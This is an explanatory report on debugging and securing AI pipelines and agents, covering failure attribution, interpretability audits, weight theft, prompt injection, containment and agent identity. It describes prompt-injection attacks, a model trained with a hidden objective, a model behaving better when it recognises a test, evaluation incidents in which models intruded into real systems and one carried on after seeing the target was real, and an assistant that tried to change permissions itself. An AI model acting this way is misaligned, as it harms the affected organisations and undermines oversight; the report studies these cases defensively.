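Lee is right that recording the hand-offs is easy, at least in a fixed workflow, but someone with the record may still be unable to find the fault.

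### What goes wrong between components

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) closely analysed 150 traces from systems of several language-model agents and listed the types of failure they found. They also assembled a dataset of more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven software frameworks, with a language model helping to label them. In the original validation, cited by *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), the model's labels were 94 percent accurate against those of experts.

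The 14 types fall into three groups. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports that 44.2 percent of failures are problems of system design, such as disobeying the task specification. Another 32.3 percent are problems between agents, and 23.5 percent are failures to check the work properly. The date error would probably belong to the second group, which includes going ahead despite an ambiguity instead of asking for clarification.

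These figures don't measure the share of failures that internal methods can explain. An agent may ignore another agent's message because of something inside its model, and a design problem may be a vague instruction that a person wrote. The mix of failures also varies between systems. Ignored input from another agent makes up only 1.9 percent of failures in that breakdown, but it was one of the two dominant errors when *Ask Your Advisor* applied the same list to its own failed runs.

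*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case closer to the insurer's pipeline. A sequence of model calls estimated a probability, but the later stages never checked whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance, and the final estimate was far too confident. The insurer would have the same problem if its drafting call treated "possibly fraudulent" as established.

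Some faults between components are much easier to catch. *MASLab* (2025) analysed the errors of a multi-agent system called AgentVerse, running on a small Qwen model. On two sets of exam questions, 53 and 57 percent of the errors occurred because a model did not produce the required format. Ordinary code can detect a formatting error at the hand-off, but it would not detect the date error, because 3 April and 4 March are both valid dates.

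### How often tracing finds the fault

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether a language model could find the responsible component and step from a trace. They collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Step t is a decisive error if

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

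The steps before t stay the same in the corrected run, and the later steps adjust to the correction. If several steps meet this condition, the earliest one counts. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures, nearly half an hour per failure, and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels.

GPT-4o then read the traces in three ways: all at once, one step at a time until it saw a mistake, or by repeatedly choosing the half that contained the mistake. Reading everything at once named the component most accurately, at 53.5 percent, compared with about 21 percent for random guessing. Reading step by step was best for finding the exact step, but its accuracy of 14.2 percent was barely better than the 12 percent expected from guessing. In the longest traces, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had close to zero accuracy at finding the step.

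Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the same benchmark in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. The benchmark's short traces average 9 steps and its long ones average 29. The table combines their results with Zhang and colleagues' results for random guessing and for GPT-4o reading step by step.

| Judge | Component, short traces | Exact step, short traces | Component, long traces | Exact step, long traces |
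|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 20% | 34% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

Judging by the percentages for the newer models, the test set has only about 63 short and 28 long traces, so Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 differ by a single trace on the last measure. The benchmark has also been public since 2025, so the newer models may have seen it in training. Even so, the improvement on long traces is too large to dismiss. The best models now usually name the right component but still miss the exact step more than half the time.

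Knowing roughly where an error occurred can be enough. In *DeFA* (2026), judges that read step by step found the exact step in 22 to 27 percent of cases and came within three steps in about 60 percent. Coming within three steps would save an engineer a lot of reading in a run of 100 steps, but it wouldn't narrow the search in a pipeline with three calls.

Failures are also easier to locate when the trace records what each component received as well as what it produced. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failed runs with complete records of this kind. With the full records, a judge correctly identified the component responsible in 66 percent of cases and the step in 30 percent. With only the outputs, it identified the component in 54 percent and the step in 17 percent. Rerunning the system from suspicious steps raised accuracy on the step to 33 percent.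 The insurer could record the inputs and rerun steps with fairly little extra work, since its code already assembles every input and can repeat any call.

People also disagree about where a fault lies, partly because they define responsibility differently. If the extraction call misreads an amount and the verifier misses it, Zhang and colleagues would blame the extraction call, whose error came first. Chen and colleagues would blame the verifier, because the system could still have recovered until the verifier missed the error. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators trained on the same guidelines all chose the same point of failure in only 74 percent of cases.

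### Whether dividing a system makes it easier to trace

These studies give little support to the idea that faults are easier to find in a system with more parts. Chen and colleagues' collection included a single software agent whose planning and tool-use modules counted as components. The judge identified the right module in 64 percent of the agent's failures and the right step in 30 percent, almost the same rates as for the two multi-agent systems.

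*CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves single-agent runs out of its tests on a larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, because models already find nearly all the faults in them. The benchmark may be too easy for this to be strong evidence against Lee. According to *ReCast* (2026), researchers created each of the benchmark's 12,326 failures by inserting a single error that changed the outcome of a successful run. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in the benchmark that let a predictor match or beat GPT-4.1 without comparing one step with another.

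The same audit examined a benchmark that mixes inserted errors with natural ones. A classifier that read one turn at a time did worse than GPT-4.1 on the natural errors and tied with it overall only because it did better on the inserted ones. The date error is a natural one, and finding it requires comparing the policyholder's form with the classifier's decision.

None of these benchmarks represents Lee's case well, because their agents mostly choose their own steps and exchange free-form messages. The claims pipeline has three model calls, each with a defined output. An engineer can check the extracted amount against the form, the category against the insurer's rules, and the letter against both. Lee is therefore probably right about fixed workflows like this one. The advantage comes from knowing what each hand-off should contain, which requires a fixed task and a preset path. Dividing the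 maintenance agent's work among ten subagents would produce more hand-offs to read, but there would still be no correct version to compare them with.

### What internal methods find in one model

Internal methods are better suited to faults that a model carries from one task to another. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave a model such a fault. They taught it about errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model then did other things it had learned reward models favour, including some that its training had never rewarded.

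Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them discovered it. Those three had access to the model's parameters and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's activations into features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. But they also searched the training data and found prompts that exposed the model's objective, so the exercise is better evidence for the value of access to parameters and training data than for the value of interpretability alone. Researchers had also planted the objective, and one that arose naturally might be less distinct.

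This kind of audit would not explain the date error, since neither model had a hidden objective. It could help if the drafting model had learned to favour the insurer over policyholders. In that case, tracing might show that the letters were wrong, and the audit might find the cause, which would alert every other company using the same model.

Anthropic has used interpretability methods in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. In 2025, its researchers identified representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with fake or suspicious situations, and suppressed them. In some tests the model then misbehaved more often, which suggests that its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test. This finding matters to an insurer deciding how far to trust a developer's safety results, but it would not help the insurer find a fault in a hand-off between models,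 because the fault would occur whether or not the models represented the claim as real.

Zheng and colleagues come closest to using internal methods on the hand-offs themselves. They looked inside the model that was reading the trace, not inside the agents that had failed. As the judge processed each step, they took its activations x and computed a score

s(x) = w · x + b

where w and b are values learned from traces with known faults. The step with the highest score is the predicted fault. This simple classifier is called a linear probe. With a Qwen model of 7 billion parameters as the judge, the probe found the exact step in 48 percent of short traces and 29 percent of long ones. The best prompts got 14 and 7 percent from the same model.

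Zheng and colleagues conclude that models often encode the location of a fault without stating it. To test this, they identified the parts of the network that attended most to the faulty step and strengthened their influence on the answer. The Qwen model's own answers then improved to 30 and 11 percent. The intervention needed no labels for the new traces, although they had used labelled traces to choose the parts.

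The probe had an advantage over the prompts because it was trained on labelled failures from the same benchmark. It may have learned what faulty steps in that benchmark tend to look like, rather than detecting information about the fault that the model already represented. The audit's findings about other benchmarks make this a serious possibility. The largest model with a probe had 7 billion parameters. On short traces, the best commercial models did slightly better than any probe when asked the question directly. Still, this approach could help with faults like the date error, because the judge has access to both sides of the hand-off.

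### Whether interpretability is worth more for agents

An agent's aims affect every step it chooses. If the maintenance agent has learned to value passing tests more than working software, that preference can influence thousands of actions. Each might look reasonable to a monitor, and tracing is weakest on long runs. In the extraction call, the same preference could affect only a few fields, which the insurer can check against the form. So for any one deployment, research that reveals a model's aims should be worth more in an agent world than in a services world.

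Discovering a hidden objective in a foundation model may prevent more harm per agent than per service, but the total can still be higher for services because one model may support a great many of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the discovery prevents 1 unit of harm in each service and 50 in each agent. If 1,000 services or ten agents run on the model, it would prevent 1,000 units of harm in the services world and 500 in the agent world.

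This reply is convincing for faults in a shared model, and it justifies a developer's work on interpretability in either case. It does not cover failures that arise between components, such as mismatched date formats, because auditing the model would not reveal them. It also assumes that somebody with access to the model does the work. An insurer that buys model calls over the internet usually cannot see the activations and has to rely on the developer. The fourth team in the auditing exercise was similarly limited, with only prompts to work with.

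Tracing keeps some of its value for agents. The maintenance agent passes notes to itself, and it can misread them much as the classification call misread the date. The methods for finding such errors also apply to agents, but current judges already do badly on traces far shorter than the maintenance agent's.

### What pipeline-level interpretability would have to show

Explaining each model separately would not be enough to explain the pipeline. An explanation of the date error would have to show that the extraction call passed on a date meaning 3 April and that the classification call processed it as 4 March. Researchers could start with a method from Drexler's report, which tests whether an opaque representation contains some kind of information by training another network to extract it. They could extract the month from each model's activations and look for hand-offs where the two months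 differ. Drexler limits this method to representations that are not "adversarially opaque", so it might fail if a model concealed the information.

To show that a disagreement caused the rejection, the researchers would also have to rewrite the date as "3 April 2026", rerun the classification call and see whether the insurer now accepts the claim. This test doesn't require access to activations, so the insurer could run it on models from any supplier.

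The method would then need to work on failures that occurred naturally, including those where no single step looks wrong. It should clearly outperform a reader that sees one step at a time, since otherwise it may only be detecting obvious mistakes. Trained annotators all agree in only about three cases in four, so it is fairer to test whether repairing the hand-off the method identifies prevents the failure on new claims than to require the method to match every human label. Without such evidence, the method could do harm. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) warns that superficial monitoring can make an unreliable system look trustworthy.

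## Security of model weights and of deployed agents

The model parameters, or weights, that helped auditors find a planted objective would be just as useful to a thief. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitors and can fine-tune away its refusals.

Security work on AI has to address two threats besides theft. An outsider may divert a deployed system from its job, for example by hiding instructions in a document that the system reads. A system may also break into computers it is not authorised to access. Encrypting the weights does not stop a hostile web page from misleading the software-maintenance agent, and an employee can still copy the weights even if the agent is well contained.

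### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of weight theft uses a scale that RAND (2024) introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights*, based on a literature review and interviews with about 30 experts. The report concentrates on weights because they combine everything that is expensive about making a model: computing power, data and improvements in training methods. Reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but RAND estimated that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

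The scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each is defined by the attackers that a system at that level can probably stop, and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attempts by better hackers | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Keeping weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
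| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make copying difficult, fewer people with access, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Hardware limits on output work because the weights are so large. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and only 1 megabyte per second can leave the machines that hold them, copying them would take about 23 days, which gives a security team time to notice. The same limit still allows well over 100,000 words of answers per second. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and would seriously hamper legitimate work.

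RAND also lists 38 ways to steal weights, including exploiting outdated software, bribing staff and staging armed break-ins. Strong protection against one does not make up for weak protection against another. An encrypted, closely guarded server does little good if a researcher has left a second copy of the weights somewhere less secure.

The levels are based on expert judgement and are least certain at the top. Some experts believed that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable and expected that developers would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

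### How far the laboratories say they have come

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires extra safeguards during development, as well as before release, once a model reaches a critical threshold. OpenAI acted on this in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes stronger encryption and protection of the weights, isolated test environments and restricted network access. The company also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. The announcement doesn't specify a RAND level or the kind of attacker the protections should stop, so outsiders cannot tell how strong they are.

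Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets a goal of being highly protected against most attackers who try to steal the company's model weights, but says the company cannot guarantee how effective its protections will be against future attackers. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks, which SL5 requires, would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes of isolated environments, mainly to learn how much they would reduce productivity, and planned to run some models in isolation soon. It had given less attention to the corresponding physical security. A broader programme to harden its systems is due to finish in July 2027.

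Anthropic describes such goals as "not hard commitments", though it publicly grades its own progress toward them. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's recommendations for the whole industry include SL4.

Work on SL5 is at an early stage. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay by Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study, proposes a national programme to reach it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, an attempt to turn SL5 into requirements for data centres, is in its first revision.

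### One file behind services and agents

Protecting the weights does not depend on any of the five bounding assumptions. The insurer's pipeline and the maintenance agent can run on the same weights, and a thief who steals them can build either kind of system, whichever kind the developer's customers were using. Work on encryption, access control and limits on output should therefore keep nearly all its value if AI moves from bounded services to autonomous agents.

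Some security work may become more valuable if AI arrives as autonomous agents. A developer that lets agents do its research gives them access to the systems where it trains and stores models. An interface that stops a dishonest engineer from copying the weights can also stop an agent from doing so. Anthropic plans to have central records of its critical development work by January 2027 and to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, both people and AI systems.

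An attacker might alter the weights instead of stealing them, perhaps to make a model serve the attacker's goals. Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes a prototype that checks whether an output came from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all model outputs in its internal traffic, which has so far exposed one harmless glitch. The check is equally useful whether the output is a drafted letter or an agent's command.

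Protecting model weights could become easier or harder if AI arrives as bounded services. Fewer files would be worth stealing if companies went back to small specialised models. But if customers ran the models on their own premises, there would be more copies to guard, many of them held by companies with weaker security than the developer's.

Even if a model's weights were perfectly protected, a rival could obtain its abilities in other ways. It could train its own model on the original's answers, which is called distillation, or learn the methods that made the original good. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways such knowledge might leak. Some insights fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, so limits on output would not contain them. The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of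 it, which slows research. Like weight protection, this defence works the same way whether customers use services or agents.

### How long a stolen model stays exceptional

Securing model weights is useful in both scenarios, but how much of a security budget it deserves also depends on how far open models trail closed ones. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. RAND points out that guarding copies of a model has no value once its weights are public. If an open model of equal ability will appear four months later, preventing a theft mostly delays the thief by four months. If the lag were a year, the same security would delay the thief by a year.

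Deployed agents, by contrast, already hold passwords and access keys, so someone who hijacks one can do damage the same day. As companies give agents more access, securing them becomes more valuable, while the value of securing the weights stays about the same. Weight security could therefore deserve a smaller share of the budget if AI arrives as autonomous agents, even though almost all of the work on it would still apply.

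One reply is that the most dangerous models are the ones most worth stealing, and four months is a long time for a thief to have one before open models catch up. OpenAI believes that Astra can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. RAND treats access to large numbers of such flaws as one thing that distinguishes states from other attackers. A criminal group with Astra's weights might gain some of that ability, and the later release of an equally capable open model would not undo the harm it did. OpenAI also limits Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, but that limit would not stop someone who had stolen the weights from using those abilities.

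The four-month estimate may also be a poor guide to these models. It is an average for general ability, and the lag could be longer or shorter for a dangerous skill such as hacking. A thief might take a model months before its release, which would lengthen the thief's lead. Developers of open models might also keep their riskiest models closed.

The reply seems right for the few models that reach critical thresholds, but much less so for the rest. If an open model could already process insurance claims as well as the model an insurer gets from its supplier, a thief would gain little from stealing the supplier's weights, and the supplier could reasonably spend more on protecting its customers' agents. RAND likewise suggests matching the protection to a model's assessed risk. That risk will change because, as Nevo warns, AI will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. Defences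 that stop a criminal group today may not stop it once it has better models.

### Hidden instructions in a claim form and on a web page

Prompt injection is the main way for an outsider to divert a deployed system without stealing anything. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read. This can work because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart.

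In the insurer's pipeline, a dishonest policyholder might include text in a claim form that instructs the model to treat the claim as routine. Even if the extraction call follows the instruction, it can return only a policy number, a date, a type of damage and an amount, because the code accepts nothing else. The likely result is one wrong category or one inflated payment, which the claims handler may notice. The injected text cannot make the pipeline email anyone or open another customer's file, because no step does those things.

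The maintenance agent reads documentation, error reports and web pages written by strangers. If the agent follows an instruction that an attacker has planted in one of these texts, the attacker gains the use of a command line, the code repository, an internet connection and any passwords the agent holds. The agent could leak the company's secrets or add a flaw to software that thousands of customers install. It may also save the planted instruction in its notes and follow it again the next day.

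The expected damage can be written as

D = n × s × h

where n is the number of hostile items the system reads, s the chance that each one diverts it, and h the harm that its permissions then allow. Suppose both systems read 10 hostile items a year and each item has a 5 percent chance of success. If a successful attack costs £2,000 in the pipeline and £500,000 with the agent, the expected losses are £1,000 and £250,000. (All of these numbers are invented.) To bring the agent's loss down to the pipeline's by better detection alone, the company would have to reduce the chance of success from 5 percent to 0.02 percent. If it took away the agent's access to live customer systems and this cut the possible harm to £20,000, the expected loss would fall to £10,000 with no improvement in detection.

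Detection is also a weak defence against a persistent attacker. If a filter stops 99 percent of hostile instructions, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* likewise notes that any probabilistic defence will sometimes miss. The company's engineers have therefore put most of their effort into limiting what an agent can do, through sandboxes and restrictions on outgoing connections, though they report that many of their most surprising security failures have occurred in these controls too.

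Filters trained to recognise hostile instructions should transfer fairly well from services to agents, because the text looks similar in both settings. But a filter that is good enough for a pipeline may be inadequate for an agent, where each missed instruction does much more harm.

### Separating instructions from data

In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL, a defence that does not depend on recognising an attack. It divides the work between two models and ordinary software. The first model receives only the user's request and turns it into a short program. The second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted material and returns values such as a date or a name. The software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks every tool call against a security policy.

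Suppose the engineer asks the maintenance agent to look up the current version of the payments library in its online guide, write the number into a configuration file and email the team. The first model writes those three steps as a program before the guide is opened. A hidden instruction in the guide to send the company's passwords to a stranger would have no effect, because the program has no such step and the model that reads the guide cannot add one. The guide can still supply a false version number, so a policy could require the engineer's approval before a value from the internet goes anywhere sensitive.

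Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in everyday tasks such as handling email. An agent protected by CaMeL completed most of the tasks, but fewer than an undefended agent did. Someone also has to write the policies, and users who receive too many approval requests may start to grant them without reading them.

CaMeL in effect puts a fixed workflow inside an agent. A model writes a new program for each request, and the program's code then determines the order of the steps. This restores the preset path, one of the bounding assumptions, and CaMeL's security comes largely from it. The insurer's pipeline already has a preset path, so CaMeL would add less there.

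The same feature limits CaMeL's use for long projects. The maintenance agent cannot write its whole program in advance, because later steps depend on error messages that have not yet appeared. Writing a new program after each error would require the planning model to read the message, which would expose the model to untrusted text if the message came from outside the company. CaMeL should therefore be most valuable in an agent world where many tasks are short enough to plan in advance, and less valuable for agents that work on their own for days.

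### Tests that reached real companies

An AI system can become a security problem without being attacked. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incident was in April.

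The models were supposed to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of information. They were told that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left a connection open. The models ran without the filters and monitoring that protect the public versions. They used basic techniques, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

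Three models were involved, and they responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real but carried on, at one point reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned early on that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised its target was real. Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison, so they are weak evidence that newer models behave better.

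Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. That view is reasonable for the open connection and for the models that had been told there was no connection. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that the system was real. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Rep. Casar complains that Anthropic has not fully answered whether these three incidents are the only ones.

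Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, distinguishes failures of containment, in which an agent breaks through the barriers around it, from failures of authority, in which it uses access it already has for something outside its task. The attack on Hugging Face was a failure of containment, while AISI's incident was a failure of authority because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. Anthropic's case falls between the two because the agents went through an unintended gap. Checking the connections before the tests would have prevented it but would not have helped AISI, which needed a way to limit what its agents did online.

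Research on containing agents would keep much of its value in a services world, because developers would still need secure environments for testing models in strong scaffolds, even if every paying customer ran a fixed workflow. All three incidents happened during tests, not in products that customers were using. Containment for everyday products matters mainly where companies use agents. The insurer's extraction call, for example, has no internet connection to misuse.

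### Treating models as insiders

Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, recommends treating advanced models "like insider risks". He reasons that any capable actor with access to important systems, even one that is not malicious, can make mistakes or come under someone else's control. This approach covers both an agent diverted by a hostile web page and one that oversteps its task unprompted, so the company can limit the damage before it knows the cause.

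Microsoft's new controls give an agent only the permissions that an approved task requires, and reduce them if its behaviour becomes suspicious. For example, an agent that handles expenses might encounter hidden instructions and attempt something unrelated to its job. The system could then stop it from approving expenses but still let it review them, and could shut it down if the risk kept rising. This description comes from Microsoft, which sells the controls, and doesn't show how well they work.

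On RAND's scale, protection against insiders begins at SL3. If agents are treated like insiders, an AI developer whose agents work inside its own network would need at least SL3, even if it did not fear organised crime. Otherwise, an attacker could use prompt injection to divert one of those agents and steal the weights.

The comparison with employees is less apt when a company runs many copies of one model, because the copies share weaknesses. One employee's dishonesty is little evidence about the others, and a criminal who has bribed one has to start again with the next. But an instruction that diverts one agent may divert hundreds of others that read the same page. A company that sets permissions for each agent separately, as it would for employees, could therefore badly underestimate the damage they might do together.

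## Audit logs, permissions and agent identity

Before a company can limit what an agent does with its access, it has to know what access the agent has and whose authority the agent is using. Audit logs record what happened, permissions set out what a person or program may do, and an identity scheme establishes who acted and for whom. If a flaw turns up in the company's payment software, the log can show which command introduced it, and the permissions can show whether the software-maintenance agent was allowed to run that command. The identity records can show whether the agent was working for the engineer at the time.

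### One request in each system

The insurer's pipeline processes each claim under a service account, a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. The account can read claim files and save draft letters, but it can't make payments. Every claim goes through the same steps, so the insurer can set these permissions once. The log needs to record the claim number, the version of each model, the input and output of each model call, and the name of the handler who signed the letter. The pipeline always acts for the insurer, so one service account is enough to identify it.

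Fixed permissions suit the maintenance agent badly because nobody knows at the start which files, packages and systems the job will require. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, rules out the easiest solution, which is to let the agent use the engineer's own login. Nobody could then tell the agent's actions from the engineer's, and the agent could reach everything the engineer can. Thakker would give the agent its own identity and attach the engineer's to each request, so that the agent can do only what both are allowed to do. Microsoft's new controls, as Help Net Security describes them, also restrict an agent to its current task.

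If E is the set of things the engineer may do, A the set the agent may do and T the set the task requires, the agent's authority is

E ∩ A ∩ T

Suppose the engineer may read payroll records and the agent may edit the company's website. Neither permission is in all three sets, so the agent can't do either while it works on the payments library. This applies least privilege, the principle that each person or program should have only the access its job requires.

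The agent can pass part of its authority to a subagent, but the subagent should never receive more than the agent has. The job might be divided like this:

| Part of the job | Authority | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the code and runs the tests | Read the code repository and edit a separate copy | One hour, renewable while the job is open |
| A subagent updates the documentation | Edit the documentation folder in that copy | One hour |
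| The agent proposes the finished change | Submit one change for review | After one use |
| The change goes into the live product | None for the agent; a release service acts once the engineer approves | Does not apply |

A three-day job would need 71 renewals after the first hour, and the company could refuse the next one if the engineer had cancelled the job. Expiry achieves little, though, if the agent also holds a refresh token, which can be used to obtain new credentials. Thakker regards a refresh token kept beside a short-lived credential as, in effect, a long-lived secret.

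### How systems pass on limited authority

Many online services use a standard called OAuth 2.0, which lets a user give one program limited access to an account without sharing a password. The program receives a token, a digital pass that other systems check before they act. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product developer Vivek Vuppala recommends two extensions of OAuth for agents. With the first, token exchange, the maintenance agent would get its authority roughly as follows:

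1. The engineer signs in and starts the job, which produces a token for the engineer.
2. The agent sends this token to an authorisation server, together with proof of its own identity.
3. The server checks both and issues a new token that names the engineer and the agent.
4. The code repository checks the new token before each action and logs both names.

The second extension, rich authorisation requests, makes permissions narrower. An ordinary permission might cover editing any repository, whereas a rich request can name one action on one resource, such as submitting one change to the payments repository. With either extension, the company still has to decide how much authority the engineer may delegate, and the repository has to enforce that limit.

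An approval is useful only if the agent can't grant it to itself. An agent that controls the engineer's browser could press the approve button, so Vuppala suggests that risky actions require something the agent can't produce, such as a fingerprint check. The record should contain exactly what the engineer saw. The release service should take the details of the change from that record, because an agent could otherwise get one change approved and submit another.

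As with CaMeL, people may stop reading approval requests if they are frequent. In August 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described a way to reduce the number of approvals needed, according to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊*, a Japanese report on the agency's advice. Under a "flight plan", a person approves a range of actions in advance, and the system stops the agent if it goes outside that range. This works for the payments library only if the engineer can predict the range, which is easier than predicting each step.

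### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that uses its authority for the wrong party because a person or something it has read steered it. Vuppala's team came close to creating one while testing an assistant that could file requests for access to company data. When a tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and that the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permissions directly, although nobody had attacked it or told it to do this.

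When a user urgently asks an AI assistant for access, the assistant may try to grant it. If the assistant runs under an administrator's account, the change succeeds and the log shows only that an administrator made it. If the assistant has its own identity and no right to grant access, the application can refuse the change. Vuppala recommends testing this by repeating the urgent request from the same user, then confirming that the user's permissions have not changed.

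An attacker can use prompt injection to cause the same confusion deliberately, and keeping passwords away from the agent doesn't prevent it. Some companies use a proxy that adds the password to each request the agent sends to other systems, so the agent never sees it. An attacker can't steal the password from the agent, but the proxy will also add it to harmful requests. Thakker therefore wants proxies to have a separate identity for each agent, narrow permissions and a list of approved destinations.

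The insurer's extraction call has no authority of its own, so there is little risk of it becoming a confused deputy, but the surrounding code does have authority. If that code paid claims automatically, a policyholder who inflated the extracted amount would be using the service account's authority without logging in.

### Delegation chains and IDs for agents

OAuth was designed for situations where a person is present to give consent and access is delegated only once, from a user to one program. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the standards, points out that autonomous agents break both assumptions. The maintenance agent may need new access at three in the morning, when nobody is available to approve it, and it may pass work to a subagent that delegates some of it further. Companies that use OAuth unchanged tend to let the agent reuse the person's token or give it a broad, permanent key,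 and either choice makes it harder to hold anyone accountable.

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South and colleagues propose extending the existing standards instead of replacing them. OpenID Connect, which is built on OAuth, already has a token that carries information about the human user, and they would add equivalent information about the agent. They also consider a central server that would apply a user's rules to all of their agents, so the user would only have to set the rules once.

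*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) contains more detailed rules for chains of delegation. A system must check the whole chain, from the person to the last subagent, and each link must have no more authority than the one before it. The proposal also recommends time limits and requires a way to revoke a delegation. Under these rules, the documentation subagent couldn't release software even if the agent above it tried to grant that right, because the agent above doesn't have it either.

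All of this depends on the secret keys that sign the tokens. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack in which foreign hackers forged tokens with a stolen signing key and took more than 60,000 emails from one US agency. A delegation chain forged this way would look valid, and the log would record the wrong actor.

These schemes mainly help a company manage its own agents. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) focuses more on what outsiders can learn about an agent they encounter. It proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and making information about that instance available to anyone deciding whether to deal with it. The paper compares these to aircraft IDs, which identify a particular Boeing 747 and can also lead to information about others of the same type. It considers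 IDs most justified where a system could have a large effect, for example when it makes payments or contacts real people.

Their later paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), extends the idea to shared systems outside the agents, similar in role to HTTPS, the protocol that secures web connections. They would attribute actions to particular agents and users, shape how agents deal with one another, and help people detect and repair harm. Because these systems operate outside the model, they don't rely on it behaving well, but they do need many organisations to adopt the same protocols, whereas a company can improve its logs on its own.

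The insurer's pipeline would gain almost nothing from an instance ID, because its model calls never contact unknown parties and the insurer already knows which program is running.

### Standards and law in late 2026

The building blocks for delegation exist, but there is no complete standard for agents. NIST asked for comments on agent identity in a concept paper in February 2026. Its identity lead, Ryan Galluzzo, said that about 650 responses arrived, most with dozens of pages attached. He added that standards are normally much more mature when the agency starts this kind of project. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that he also found respondents divided, with a majority preferring to adapt existing standards rather than design new ones.

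On 27 October NIST published ten design tenets for AI agents. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal, temporary and revocable access. The part of a system that decides what to attempt should be separate from the part that decides what is allowed, and the agent should be unable to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. It plans demonstrations with commercial products and a practice guide, so companies that want tested designs will have to wait.

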